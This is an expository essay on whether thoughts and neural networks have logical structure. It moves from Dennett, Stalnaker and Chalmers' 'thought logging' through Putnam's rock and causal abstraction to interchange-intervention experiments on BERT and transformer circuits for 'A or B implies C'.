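Davidson compares different interpretations of a person to different temperature scales. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, calls this comparison flawed because he thinks two good interpretations can lead to different predictions about what will happen next, while Celsius and Fahrenheit readings never do.

Dennett's comparison starts with ten rows of ninety dots. Each row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, starting with black, so the rows together form five black bars. Listing the colour of every dot takes 900 bits. If nine dots are the wrong colour, we can instead send the rule for the bars and the positions of the exceptions. Ten bits are enough to specify any one of 900 positions, so the exceptions take about ninety bits, and the rule adds only a little. On Dennett's definition, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter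 than the full list, whether or not anyone can find that description.

The saving shrinks as the noise grows. If a quarter of the dots are wrong, giving the positions of the 225 exceptions would take 2,250 bits, more than sending the full list. A more efficient code can use the fact that three dots in four fit the rule, and needs about 730 bits. If half the dots are wrong, knowing the rule saves nothing on average, and the bars are no longer a real pattern in the data.

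Dennett then imagines two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next dot. Jones uses the simple rule for the bars and accepts frequent losses. Brown has found a regularity in what Jones treats as noise and loses only one bet in twenty, but has to calculate much more. Jones may earn just as much by placing more bets. Dennett thinks the choice of pattern depends on how much they lose from errors and how much work the calculation takes.

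Brown's pattern includes Jones's, so we might say that Brown knows more. Dennett's harder case is about two interpretations of a woman called Ella. They agree about most of what she believes and wants, but one may lead us to expect her to order steak and the other lobster. When they disagree, each is sometimes right, and neither interpreter can use those occasions to improve. Dennett concludes that both patterns may be equally real and that no deeper fact determines which beliefs are really Ella's. An interpretation can still be wrong, for instance if its defenders can only save it by inventing more and more far-fetched beliefs for her.

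The conclusion holds only if nothing in Ella's brain matches one interpretation better than the other. Fodor thought that something would, and that the errors in our everyday predictions come from interference with an orderly underlying process. Dennett shows that an orderly pattern can also arise without such a process. He prints black dots most densely around five centres, then repeatedly picks three dots in a column and gives them all the majority colour. Bars with fairly sharp edges emerge, although no step is defined in terms of bars.

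A child's choices may follow the pattern "A or B; not A; so B" without any step in her thinking that corresponds to "or". Dennett says that it can be rational to use the simplest description even if we know that a different process produced the data. That is good advice for predicting ordinary cases, but his two processes for making bars differ in unusual ones. He says the second process sometimes puts an edge after nine or eleven dots, which the first almost never does.

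His test also can't distinguish between equivalent formulas. In the matching-pairs task with ten kinds of item, a one-line rule is much shorter than a list of answers for all 10,000 arrangements of four items. But in the yes/no version, (a↔b)↔(c↔d) and (a↔c)↔(b↔d) are equally short and accurate descriptions of the same answers.

### Contents without parts

Stalnaker (1990), in *Mental Content and Linguistic Form*, denies that the content of a thought has a sentence-like structure. When we represent the world as being a certain way, we divide the ways it might be into those that fit and those that don't, and Stalnaker models the content as the set of possibilities that fit. A sentence's structure is only a recipe for finding this set. Different recipes can give the same set, as 3 × 4 and 10 + 2 both give 12.

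On this view, the fifteen ways of bracketing the matching-pairs formula have the same content, because they are true in the same eight of the sixteen possibilities.

If contents are sets of possibilities, one content entails another when every possibility in the first is also in the second. Every possibility in which Ann sang loudly is one in which she sang, so "Ann sang loudly" entails "Ann sang" without appeal to Davidson's events. "Bob woke" entails "Bob had been asleep" in the same way. Nobody has to decide how deep a formalization of the content should go. But the sets contain no "and" or "or", so they can't be used to explain why "A and B, so A" is valid in virtue of its form while "This is red, so it is not yellow" is valid for other reasons.

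The analyst still can't assign contents at will. According to Stalnaker, a state has the content that it is raining only if, under normal conditions, the thinker would be in that state only when it is raining. To be a belief, the state must also help to guide what the thinker does. In his example, Angus believes that Edinburgh is closer to Liverpool than to London. Angus says so when asked, and when he wants to take the shorter route from Edinburgh to either city, he goes to Liverpool. He may have stored this information in a mental map in which nothing corresponds to the words "closer than". It would be odd to deny that he has the belief, so when we ascribe it to him we aren't claiming that there are sentences in his head, though the example doesn't rule them out.

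### Equivalences that people miss

Those who think logical form is discovered can object that people often believe something without believing everything equivalent to it. Mathematical truths hold in every possibility, so on Stalnaker's view "seventeen is prime" and "the angles of a Euclidean triangle add up to a straight angle" have the same content, and anyone who believes the first should already believe the second. A student can also accept (a↔b)↔(c↔d) but need a proof before accepting the equivalent (a↔c)↔(b↔d).

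Reasoning in steps is just as puzzling, because if the conclusion is true in every possibility that fits the premises, someone who believes all the premises seems to have nothing left to work out. A defender of the language of thought has a simple explanation, which is that the premises and the conclusion are different inner formulas, and getting from one to the other takes time and effort.

Davidson admits his formal theory leaves no room for irrationality, because it assumes people reason perfectly. When they don't, the interpreter has to make charitable adjustments. Dennett can treat mistakes as noise, and he quotes Elizabeth Anscombe, who thought Aristotle's account of practical reasoning would generally be absurd as a description of actual mental processes, but is interesting for the order it describes in intentional action.

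But not all mistakes are random. People nearly always accept "If A then B; A; so B", but they have more trouble with "If A then B; not B; so not A", which is just as valid. Anyone who ignores this difference when betting on which inferences people will accept will lose to someone who takes it into account. By Dennett's own standard, the winner has found more of the pattern, and an obvious way to describe it is to give an account of the steps people go through. This gives Dennett a reason to ascribe more structure than a list of rational beliefs contains, though it doesn't refute him.

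Stalnaker considers several ways to explain how someone can believe one thing without believing something equivalent to it. One is that Angus believes something only if he stores it in a form like that of our sentence, but the mental map counts against this. Another is that he has to be willing to accept a sentence with the right structure. Against this, Stalnaker imagines intelligent Martians who hatch long after their parents have died and never communicate with anyone. A Martian could work out that seventeen is prime before proving anything about triangles, so the difference between the two beliefs can't depend on what it would say.

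Stalnaker suggests that people who miss an equivalence lack information about words or other representations. If O'Leary doesn't believe that all woodchucks are groundhogs, he doesn't know what the words mean. Stalnaker extends this to arithmetic by imagining a child who grew up counting in base eight. She says "twenty-six times one hundred equals twenty-six hundred", which is as obvious to her as it is to us. In our notation, her numbers are 22, 64 and 1,408. It seems wrong to say she finds it obvious that 22 × 64 = 1,408, so her belief is partly about the notation.

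The example is convincing, but the suggestion works less well for logic. A student may know what every letter in two formulas stands for and what ↔ means, and still not see that the formulas are equivalent. What each formula says follows from these facts, so if she believes everything that follows from what she knows, she should already know what both formulas say, and therefore that they are equivalent. The original problem thus returns even if we treat her ignorance as being about the symbols rather than the world.

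Stalnaker's earlier book *Inquiry* (1984) has a better answer. A person can have several separate belief states, one with the content "if A then B" and another with the content A, and reasoning combines them. Until then, none of her states has the content B. This explains why reasoning takes work without assuming that people have sentences in their heads. But it also brings back some inner structure, because facts about the thinker, rather than the analyst's choices, determine which beliefs are separate and what combines them.

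### A log of an AI system's thoughts

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, proposes describing AI systems by their propositional attitudes, which are states such as believing, wanting or supposing that something is the case. His long-term goal is "thought logging", in which a program would use facts about a system's computations, and where necessary its surroundings, to keep a running list of the system's attitudes. In his example, a chess program's log records the goal of winning, a judgment with probability 0.8 that it will win if it moves its queen to a certain square, and then the goal of making that move.

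Chalmers wants whole propositions in the log because a list of active concepts leaves out too much. A system that represents "kill humans" and one that represents "don't kill humans" may have the same two concepts active. We also need to know whether a system expects an outcome or is trying to bring it about.

All this assumes little about inner structure. Chalmers says it requires neither a language of thought nor a system built around beliefs and desires. He counts a thermostat as representing the current temperature and having a target, and he allows contents to be sets of possible worlds or map-like structures. What a state represents depends on what it carries information about and how the system uses it. Chalmers accepts that algorithmic explanations will often predict better, but he values the log because people can understand it and learn the system's reasons from it.

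A full log is probably impossible, because anyone who believes *p* arguably also believes "*p* or *q*" for every *q*, and the list of entries would be endless. Chalmers suggests recording only the attitudes that are active or most significant. The log's designers therefore decide what goes into it, but the system still determines whether an entry is true.

The logical words in an entry need not correspond to anything in the system. A chess program might just estimate each available move's chance of winning. We could fairly report one of those estimates as "If I move my queen there, I will win", with a probability of 0.8. But that would give us no reason to think the program has a general operation for "if" or could reason with conditionals about anything else.

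Chalmers also hopes for "reason logging", which would link each attitude in the log to the earlier attitudes that helped to produce it. This assumes much more, because different attitudes must correspond to states of the system that have different effects. William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon argued in 1990 that a network which stores many facts across the same weights may have no such states. If they are right about a given network, the individual entries in its log could be accurate and the links between them wrong.

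Some experiments do look for the parts of a proposition. Chalmers describes work from 2024 in which Jiahai Feng and colleagues trained one detector to find names in a language model's activations, another to find countries, and a third to match each name with its country. Together, the detectors could produce reports such as "Greg lives in Italy". The researchers chose the categories, but the method works only if the model's activations encode which name goes with which country. Chalmers calls the work suggestive, though still far from an open-ended log.

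### Relative to a scheme or true by choice

If water is at 20 degrees Celsius, "The water is at 68 degrees" is true in Fahrenheit and false in Celsius. Once we have chosen Fahrenheit, its truth depends only on the water's temperature. "A rise of one degree Celsius is a rise of 1.8 degrees Fahrenheit" is true because of how people defined the scales, and nothing that happens to any water could make it false. To tell such claims apart, we can keep the scheme fixed and ask whether the claim could have been false if the thing we are describing had been different. If so, the claim is relative to a scheme but not true by choice.

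If Jones's interpretation got Ella wrong one time in ten, that would be a fact about Ella, even though Jones chose the interpretation. The same goes for our report that Angus believes something about Edinburgh. But adopting Sagi's rule about red and green does make an inference valid in our system, though it doesn't make anyone reason that way. Similarly, a sailor off the coast of Maine can choose which map to use, but the choice doesn't change where the rocks are, so, as Dennett points out, the sailor does better with a nautical chart than with a road map of Kansas.

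An assigned structure can be objective, provided the analyst hasn't built the answer into the scheme. Dennett considers someone who names his pictures of dots A, B, C and so on, then transmits a whole picture by sending one letter. One letter is enough only because the receiver already has the pictures. A system with a name for every possible picture of 900 dots would need names as long as the full list of dots. Similarly, an analyst who invents the translation between a formula and a thinker's states after seeing how the thinker behaves can hide the data in the translation, so the translation's length has to count as part of the description.

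## What it takes to implement a logical structure

An analyst who can freely choose how to translate an object's physical states into computational states can find any computation in almost any object. Hilary Putnam argued this in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), and John Searle argued in 1990 that a wall runs the word-processing program WordStar under a suitable interpretation. Anyone who claims that a brain or a neural network implements a logical formula therefore needs a definition of implementation that excludes such cases.

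### Putnam's rock

Putnam's argument concerns finite automata, machines with a fixed list of states and a rule for which state follows which. A simple one alternates between two states, K and L. In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, Chalmers (1996) explains how a rock is supposed to implement this automaton between 12:00 and 12:07.

1. Radiation and gravity from its surroundings keep changing the rock slightly, so it is never in exactly the same total state twice.
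2. We can therefore group its total states minute by minute, calling the first minute's group s₁, the second minute's s₂, and so on up to s₇.
3. We label the rock K whenever it is in s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇, and L whenever it is in s₂, s₄ or s₆.
4. The rock then goes through K, L, K, L, K, L, K, and each state causes the next, as the automaton requires.

The same method works for any automaton of this kind. We could also label the first minute "if A then B", the second "A" and the third "B", and conclude that the rock has made an inference. If this were enough to implement a logical structure, we couldn't explain why a child picks the right cup by saying that her brain implements "or", because the cup would implement it too.

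Chalmers objects that Putnam's labels only cover what the rock actually did. To implement the automaton, the rock would have to go from K to L however it got into K. If a passing lorry had shaken it at 12:03, it might have ended up in a state with no label. An automaton may also have rules that it doesn't use on a given run, such as "go from M to N", and Putnam's labels don't specify what the rock would do in M. Chalmers doesn't rely on the objection that "s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇" isn't a natural state, because he sees no objective distinction between natural and unnatural states that would support it.

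Cases that don't occur are especially important for logic. Suppose a device receives two true inputs and outputs "true". It could be computing "A and B", "A or B", "if A then B" or "A if and only if B". Only its responses to other inputs distinguish these, and it may never receive them. Bishop (2002) argues in *Counterfactuals cannot count* that over a limited period every open system goes through the states that an automaton goes through on one run, which is a weaker conclusion than Putnam's. Even if he is right, a single run doesn't determine which of these four structures the system has.

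### Separate parts

Chalmers noticed that requiring the right behaviour in cases that didn't occur isn't enough. Suppose an object contains a clock, which reliably goes through different states in sequence, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it and could be as simple as marks on a rock. We want this object to implement an automaton that alternates between K and L, and that would go from M to N and from N to K. We label the clock's successive states K, L, K, L when the dial is in its first position, and M, N, K, L when it is in its second. Every transition is then reliable, including those that never happen, because the object would have gone from M to N if someone had set the dial differently. Any object with a clock and a dial therefore implements every automaton that takes no input.

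In response, Chalmers (2012) turns to combinatorial-state automata in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*. The overall state of such an automaton is a list of components, and each component has a rule that determines its next value from the input and the current values of all the components. To implement the automaton, a physical system must have a separate part for each component, most naturally a separate region, and these parts must affect one another as the rules require for every combination of values.

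This condition is demanding. A system with a thousand components, each with ten possible values, has 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible combinations, and each has to lead to the right one of 10¹⁰⁰⁰ successors. Chalmers puts the chance that an arbitrary set of states would satisfy these constraints at less than one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ raised to the power of 10¹⁰⁰⁰. He has no reason to think that Searle's wall satisfies them.

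To implement the matching-pairs formula, (a↔b)↔(c↔d), the system would need one part to indicate whether the first pair matches, another to indicate whether the second does, and a third to give the answer. If someone forced the first part into "match" while the second stayed at "no match", the third would have to become "no".

Chalmers accepts that a system can implement many computations at once, as a desktop computer runs a text editor and a clock, and that our interests determine which one we talk about. But he thinks it is an objective question whether the system implements any particular computation. Oron Shagrir thinks simultaneous implementation is a more serious problem, at least for the view that implementing the right automaton is enough for having a mind.

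Requiring separate regions suits computer chips better than neural networks with overlapping encodings, where the same units may carry both comparisons. Chalmers mentions possible alternatives to separate regions, and causal abstraction provides one.

### Causal abstraction

Geiger and colleagues define implementation as a relation between two causal models, one of the detailed system and one of the high-level algorithm. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) presents the general theory behind the definition.

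A causal model consists of variables and mechanisms. Each variable has a range of possible values, and its mechanism is a function that determines its value from the values of other variables. The model of the matching-pairs formula has four inputs, *a* to *d*, and three more variables with the mechanisms

m₁ = a↔b

m₂ = c↔d

answer = m₁↔m₂.

We run the model by setting the inputs and working out the other values in order. We intervene on it by replacing a mechanism with a fixed value. For example, if we set m₂ to "true", it no longer depends on *c* and *d*. On the input "yes, no, yes, no", where neither pair matches, this changes the answer from "yes" to "no".

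To compare the algorithm with a network, we assign each of the algorithm's variables a group of the network's units. The groups can't overlap, and some units may belong to no group. We also need a rule for each group that translates its activations into a value of the variable, such as "true" or "false". We can use these rules to translate interventions too, so setting the units in m₁'s group to activations that translate as "true" counts as setting m₁ to "true".

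The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if two procedures always give the same result. In one, we intervene on the network, run it and translate the values of its units. In the other, we translate the intervention first and then run the algorithm. In symbols,

τ(Run(L, i)) = Run(H, ω(i)).

Here L is the network, H is the algorithm and i is an intervention on the network. Run gives the values of all the variables after an intervention, τ translates values and ω translates interventions. Englberger and Dhami (2025), in *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified*, also explain their version of the condition as a requirement that the order of the two steps doesn't matter. Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, treat an equation of this kind as the fundamental rule of abstraction, but say that researchers have not agreed on which of several related definitions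 suits which situation.

### The matching-pairs network in numbers

The small network that Geiger and colleagues build by hand has four inputs, two layers of four units and one output. If we write "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0, the first layer is

h₁ = max(0, a − b), h₂ = max(0, b − a), h₃ = max(0, c − d), h₄ = max(0, d − c),

where max(0, n) replaces a negative number with zero. The second layer is

g₁ = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄), g₂ = max(0, h₃ + h₄ − h₁ − h₂), g₃ = max(0, h₁ + h₂), g₄ = max(0, h₃ + h₄),

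and the output is

y = max(0, g₁ + g₂ − 0.99g₃ − 0.99g₄).

The sum h₁ + h₂ is 1 if the shapes differ and 0 if they match, and h₃ + h₄ does the same for the faces. If exactly one pair matches, y is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01. If both pairs match, every unit is 0 and so is y. If both differ, the weighted sum is −1.98, which becomes 0. An output of 0 therefore means "yes" and 0.01 means "no". The last two weights have to be negative, because with +0.99 the output would be 1.98 when both pairs differ, a wrong "no".

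| Input (a, b, c, d) | h₁ to h₄ | g₁ to g₄ | y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | yes |
| 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | yes |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01 | no |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | no |

To show that the formula is a causal abstraction of this network, Geiger and colleagues assign h₁ and h₂ to m₁, and h₃ and h₄ to m₂. Each variable is "true" when its two units are equal. They leave the units g₁ to g₄ unassigned.

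To carry out an interchange intervention, we run the network on the base input 1, 0, 1, 0 and replace h₁ and h₂ with the values they have on the source input 1, 1, 1, 1. The first layer changes from 1, 0, 1, 0 to 0, 0, 1, 0. The second layer becomes 0, 1, 0, 1, the output rises from 0 to 0.01, and the answer changes from "yes" to "no", as the formula predicts.

The hidden units also rule out the rival formula (a↔c)↔(b↔d). All eight are 0 on both 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1, 1, 0, 0, but *a* matches *c* only on the first of these inputs. So no translation of the hidden units alone, however complicated, can recover whether *a* matches *c*.

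The translation only works for activations that some input produces. If we set h₁ and h₂ both to 1, which no input does, they are equal and so translate as a match, but their sum is 2 and the rest of the network responds as if the shapes differed. The theory lets us leave the translation undefined for such states. Interchange interventions avoid the problem here because they copy a whole group's activations from a real input. *Causal Abstraction* works through a larger version of the network with three kinds of object and 81 inputs. The algorithm correctly describes that network for all 6,561 ways to choose a base and a source for one variable.

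When the match is less than perfect, researchers report the interchange intervention accuracy. Suppose we mistakenly assign only h₁ to m₁ and swap only that unit. If all inputs are equally likely, the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts in 11 of 16 cases, or about 69%. Swapping nothing would give 50%, because the source and the base agree half the time about whether the first pair matches. An assignment that leaves out half of the relevant units can therefore score well above that baseline.

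High but imperfect accuracy may also mean that the network implements the formula and sometimes makes mistakes. However, we can usually write a slightly different algorithm that includes the mistakes and fits the network perfectly. Geiger and colleagues point out that by a strict definition the network implements the second algorithm and not the formula. But then we can't say that it *misrepresents* a mismatched pair as a match, because it does exactly what its algorithm requires. They suggest that we might still prefer the formula because it is simpler, or because the larger system tends to correct the network's deviations from it.

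### Rotating the activations

The hand-built network has separate units for each comparison, but training rarely produces anything so tidy. A small model from *Causal Abstraction* shows how to deal with overlapping encodings. It computes "x₁ and x₂" from two inputs that are each 0 or 1, but its two hidden units hold the inputs in a coordinate system that we have turned by 20 degrees:

u₁ = 0.94x₁ + 0.34x₂

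u₂ = −0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂.

Its output unit turns the coordinates back, adds them and checks whether the sum is 2.

Suppose the base input is 0, 1 and we want to give x₁ the value it has on the source input 1, 0. Under the algorithm, the output should become "true", because both inputs will then count as 1. The hidden units hold 0.34, 0.94 on the base and 0.94, −0.34 on the source. If we replace only u₁ with its source value, we get 0.94, 0.94. Turning these back gives about 0.56 and 1.20, which add up to 1.77, so the output stays "false". If we instead turn both sets of activations back first, we get 0, 1 and 1, 0. Copying the source's first coordinate into the base then gives 1, 1. We turn this forward again to get 1.28, 0.60, and the output becomes "true", as predicted.

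The function that rotates the activations back is an alignment map, and an intervention that applies such a map and then swaps coordinates is a distributed interchange intervention. We knew the angle in this example, but for a trained network we have to find the map. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced *distributed alignment search*, which finds it by gradient descent, the method also used to train networks.

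1. The researcher chooses a layer and decides how many of its rotated coordinates to assign to each variable in the algorithm.
2. A program runs the network on a base and a source, rotates both lists of activations, copies the assigned coordinates from the source to the base and rotates the result back.
3. The rest of the network runs on the altered activations, and the program compares the output with what the algorithm predicts.
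4. The program adjusts the rotation slightly to reduce the error, leaves the network's own weights alone, and repeats the process with another pair of inputs.

In the first version of the method, researchers had to find by trial and error how many coordinates a variable needs. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a later version that also learns this number. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) generalises the method so that the alignment map can be any invertible function the program can learn. Each variable gets its own subspace, which is a set of the new coordinates, and a further subspace holds whatever does not affect the behaviour.

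A rotation can't separate every overlapping encoding. Englberger and Dhami describe three concepts that correspond to three directions in a two-dimensional space. At most two of these directions can be at right angles, so the concepts can't each have their own coordinate, and changing one concept will disturb another.

### A circuit that never compares the faces

Geiger and colleagues also describe a circuit that solves the matching-pairs task with a different set of internal variables. It has the mechanisms

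m₁ = a↔b

r = (a↔b)↔(c↔d)

answer = r.

The circuit computes *r* from the four inputs in a single step. That step could be a table with sixteen entries, since a causal model only specifies the resulting value for each combination of inputs. So the circuit computes whether the shapes match and whether the final answer is "yes", but it has no variable for whether the faces match.

We can add such a variable by changing the description. We keep m₁ and replace *r* with m₂ = m₁↔r. This recoding is one-to-one, because we can recover *r* as m₁↔m₂. The second pair matches exactly when m₁ and *r* agree, so m₂ always has the value of c↔d. The original circuit never compares the faces, but the recoded one does, and its answer is m₁↔m₂, exactly as in the model of the formula.

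The two descriptions differ in what counts as a single change. Suppose the input is "yes, no, yes, no" and we want the first pair to count as a match.

| What we do | m₁ | r | m₂ after recoding | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | false | true | false | yes |
| Set m₁ to "true" | true | true | true | yes |
| Set m₁ to "true" and make *r* compute c↔d | true | false | false | no |

The formula gives "no", which matches the last row. In the second row we changed only one of the circuit's own variables, but after recoding, that change alters both m₁ and m₂.

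On one side, the recoding lets us control the circuit by matching each intervention on the formula with an operation on the circuit that has the same effect. These operations are as well behaved as ordinary interventions. We can change the first match without changing the second, do the two operations in either order, and override one setting of a variable with another. If a causal explanation only has to show what would happen if things were different, as Geiger and colleagues assume, the recoding seems to be enough. We also can't object that m₂ has no part of its own, because x₁ didn't have one in the rotated model either.

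In the original circuit, m₁ has no effect on anything, so removing it would leave every answer the same. The formula's circuit can't produce an answer without m₁. In the rotated model, both hidden units contribute to the output. Evans and Davies looked for this kind of difference in speakers.

The operation in the last row is also suspicious, because to set m₁ we have to replace the mechanism for *r* with a comparison of the faces. The circuit had no mechanism that only compares the faces until we installed one. A defender could instead set *r* to "false" on this particular input, but we only know that "false" is the right value because we worked it out from the recoding.

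It is also unclear whether the circuit represents anything about the faces. According to Geiger and colleagues, for a state to represent a property, it must carry information about the property, the system must use that information, and the state must be able to misrepresent the property. Together, m₁ and *r* carry the information that the faces match, but the circuit never combines them. Geiger and colleagues suggest that in such a case we could treat the representation as an operation on the circuit instead of one of its states. That lets us keep the formula's vocabulary, but gives us little reason to think the circuit itself uses the information.

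If we want to know how the circuit gets its answers, the reasons against describing it as combining two comparisons seem stronger. *A Theory of Computational Implementation* (Rescorla, 2016) holds that a system implements a model if and only if the model accurately describes it, which requires the system to move reliably between states in accordance with the model's instructions. The two-comparison description seems inaccurate, so this definition also counts against it. But someone who accepts the recoding will say that the circuit does move between the right states once we describe them properly, so we still have to decide which descriptions to allow.

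A stricter form of causal abstraction still requires this decision. In Lorenz and Tull's version, each mechanism of the algorithm has its own counterpart among the mechanisms of the detailed system. The circuit has no mechanism that computes c↔d from *c* and *d* alone, so it fails this test without the recoding. It passes after the recoding, which makes it identical to the model of the formula.

### Which translations to allow

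Geiger and colleagues therefore define implementation relative to a class of allowed translations. On their definition, a system implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the system as re-described by at least one of these translations.

| Allowed translations | Hand-built network | Rotated "and" model | Circuit with m₁ and r |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | implements its algorithm | doesn't | doesn't |
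| Linear | implements its algorithm | implements its algorithm | doesn't |
| Any one-to-one | implements its algorithm | implements its algorithm | implements the formula |

Linear translations, such as rotations, re-describe a system using new coordinates that are weighted sums of the old ones. We can prove that none of them works for the internal states of the last circuit. The circuit's answer is *r*, which after a linear translation is a weighted sum of the new coordinates. In the formula, changing m₁ from "false" to "true" has to turn "no" into "yes" if the faces match, and "yes" into "no" if they don't. But a given change in one coordinate moves a weighted sum in the same direction whatever the other coordinate is.

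If we allowed no translations, the definition would be too strict, because networks with overlapping encodings, even those trained on this task, would count as implementing hardly any algorithms. But allowing every one-to-one translation would make the definition nearly as liberal as Putnam's. Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that, under fairly mild conditions, every network would then implement every algorithm that fits its behaviour.

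Linear translations are an attractive compromise because each unit in a network starts by computing a weighted sum of the activations below it. The next layer can therefore easily pick out information that lies along a direction in activation space, but it would have to do further computation before it could pick out m₁↔r. This reason for preferring linear translations comes from how networks work, not from the algorithm we hope to find.

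Some nonlinear translations should still be allowed. Geiger and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which small networks learned to repeat sequences of symbols. The networks stored each symbol as a direction and its position in the sequence as the size of the activations along that direction. When the same symbol occurred twice, both occurrences lay on the same line, so no rotation could give each position a coordinate of its own. If we only allowed linear translations, we would have to deny that these networks have variables for the positions, even though they use those variables to repeat the sequence.

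Geiger and colleagues don't settle on one class, and they expect the right one to differ between brains and artificial networks and between tasks. They are willing to say that a system implements an algorithm even if showing this takes an arbitrary translation, because we can still learn from the translation how to control the system. On this minimal notion, the circuit with m₁ and *r* implements the formula. But they deny that every true claim of implementation is a good explanation. For a good explanation, they also want the algorithm to help predict what the system will do in new cases.

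## Experiments that report logical structure in neural networks

If we allow linear translations but not arbitrary ones, experiments can test whether a trained network implements a given logical structure. Researchers have run such experiments since 2020, first on networks they had trained for a single logical task and later on general-purpose language models. The results support three kinds of claims, of different strengths, about what function a network computes, what its intermediate variables are, and whether its internal states are built like sentences.

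### Function, variables and format

A network can match a formula in three increasingly strong senses. It computes the formula's *function* if it gives the same answers. It has the formula's *variables* if it also has internal states that play the roles of the intermediate values, as two units together did for a↔b in the hand-built network. It has a sentence-like *format* if those states also have parts arranged like the words of a sentence, and the network moves from one state to another because of that arrangement.

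A network that computes a function perfectly may not have the variables where we look for them, as with the rotated model of "x₁ and x₂". *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar network that answers correctly on all four inputs, but its interchange intervention accuracy is only 81.25% if we assign one of its two hidden units to each input. A linear translation would solve this problem too, but Geiger and colleagues changed the network instead. They trained it on one of the failed interventions, and after one weight update every intervention gave the right result, while its answers to ordinary inputs stayed the same. They also used this kind of training to give larger networks a structure chosen in advance. So networks can acquire such variables, but we have to test whether a network trained only on right and wrong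 answers has acquired them.

*How LLMs Might Think* (Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager, 2026) discusses a strict condition on inference that Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum proposed in 2018. Under this condition, a step from one thought to another is an inference only if it follows a rule that applies to the thoughts because of their structure. For example, a rule that leads from F(x) and "if F(x), then G(x)" to G(x) must work the same way whatever F and G are. Gottlieb and colleagues point out that a thinker could have sentence-like thoughts and still move between them by association, as someone might go from "Paris" to "France". Finding the parts of a sentence inside a network would therefore not be enough to show that it makes inferences, because its next step might not depend on those parts.

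### From negation to matching pairs

In 2020 Atticus Geiger, Kyle Richardson and Christopher Potts used interchange interventions to study negation and entailment between words. Because every dog is an animal, "A dog barked" entails "An animal barked". Negation reverses the direction, so "No animal barked" entails "No dog barked". An algorithm for such cases can store which of the two words is broader in a variable and reverse the result if the sentences are negative. The title of their paper reports that neural models "partially embed theories of lexical entailment and negation", which is a qualified claim about variables.

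In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) tested a larger structure. Each problem in their task consists of two sentences, such as "Every baker eats no bread" and "No angry baker eats no bread", and the network has to classify the first as entailing the second, contradicting it or doing neither. These two contradict each other, provided there are angry bakers. The hypothesised algorithm has a tree structure. It compares matching words in the two sentences, combines the results into comparisons of whole phrases, and then combines those into a comparison of the sentences.

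A simpler pair shows what an intervention on the tree should do. "Every baker sings" entails "Every angry baker sings" because "baker" covers everyone "angry baker" covers. If a network stores this comparison of the noun phrases, replacing it with the comparison from a problem in which the first phrase is narrower should change the answer from "entails" to "neither".

The researchers trained two networks on the task. BERT, an early language model, had already learned from a large amount of ordinary text. The BiLSTM, an older kind of network, started from random weights. The training problems contained just enough information for a simple symbolic algorithm to work out the rest. BERT got 88.5% of the test problems right, while the BiLSTM got 46.3%. The BiLSTM had reached 99.4% on the training problems, so little of what it learned carried over to new sentences.

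To see whether BERT had learned the tree, Geiger and colleagues tested the tree's comparisons one at a time. They sampled 1,000 problems that the network solved and swapped the relevant activations between every two of them, making a million swaps for each location they tried in the network. They didn't expect a perfect match, so they looked for the largest group of problems within which every swap had the predicted effect. BERT had a sizeable group for almost every comparison, and the BiLSTM's groups were much smaller. The comparison of the noun phrases after the verb matched best in BERT's fourth layer, at the position of the adjective in the first sentence, but detectors that only read the activations found this comparison at nearly every location.

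These results support a claim about variables, but only for some of the problems. They also don't show that BERT has the whole tree. The researchers never swapped two comparisons at once, so BERT might store both without combining them in the way the tree requires. They also required only that at least one swap in each group change the answer, so many of the successes may have been cases where the algorithm predicted no change, which swapping irrelevant activations would also have produced.

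The 2023 paper that introduced distributed alignment search applied it to a network trained on the matching-pairs task. It looked for one variable for each of the two comparisons, and had to rotate the activations to find them. This is evidence for variables, relative to linear translations, and other researchers have since rerun the experiment with more powerful translations. The result isn't evidence for format, because the formula (a↔b)↔(c↔d) contains the same symbol three times, while the network could have learned unrelated procedures for comparing the first pair and the second.

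### A circuit for "A or B implies C"

Later experiments examined language models not trained specifically for the task. Most of these models are transformers, which keep a list of numbers for each piece of the text and update the lists layer by layer. A transformer's *attention heads* bring information to a position in the text from earlier positions, and each head calculates weights that determine how much each earlier position contributes.

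In *A Implies B*, Hong, Dikkala and colleagues (2024) gave models problems with two rules and three facts. In one problem, the rules are "A or B implies C" and "D implies E", A and D are true, B is false, and the question is whether C is true. The model has to write a short proof, which should begin with "A", the fact that makes C true. To choose this first word, it has to find the rule about C, look up the facts in that rule and pick the true one. On problems with "or", Mistral-7B wrote a correct proof 70% of the time and Gemma-2-9B 83%. The larger Gemma-2-27B scored 86% on a mixture of "or" and "and" problems.

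The researchers then asked about E instead of C, so that the proof should begin with "D", and copied the outputs of attention heads from one version of the problem into the other. In Gemma-2-9B they identified the 13 heads that matter most, which fall into four groups. To test whether these were enough, they let only the 13 respond to the question about C and fixed every other head, from the question onwards, to its activations for the question about E. The model's preference for "A" over "D" was then 94% as strong as usual. When none of the 13 responded normally, the figure was −100%, so the model preferred "D" as strongly as it usually prefers "A".

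| Group of heads | Where a typical head puts its weight | Preference for "A" without the group |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the rule | over 85% on the conclusion of the right rule | −97% |
| Carries the result to where the proof begins | about 50% on the variable in the question | −40% |
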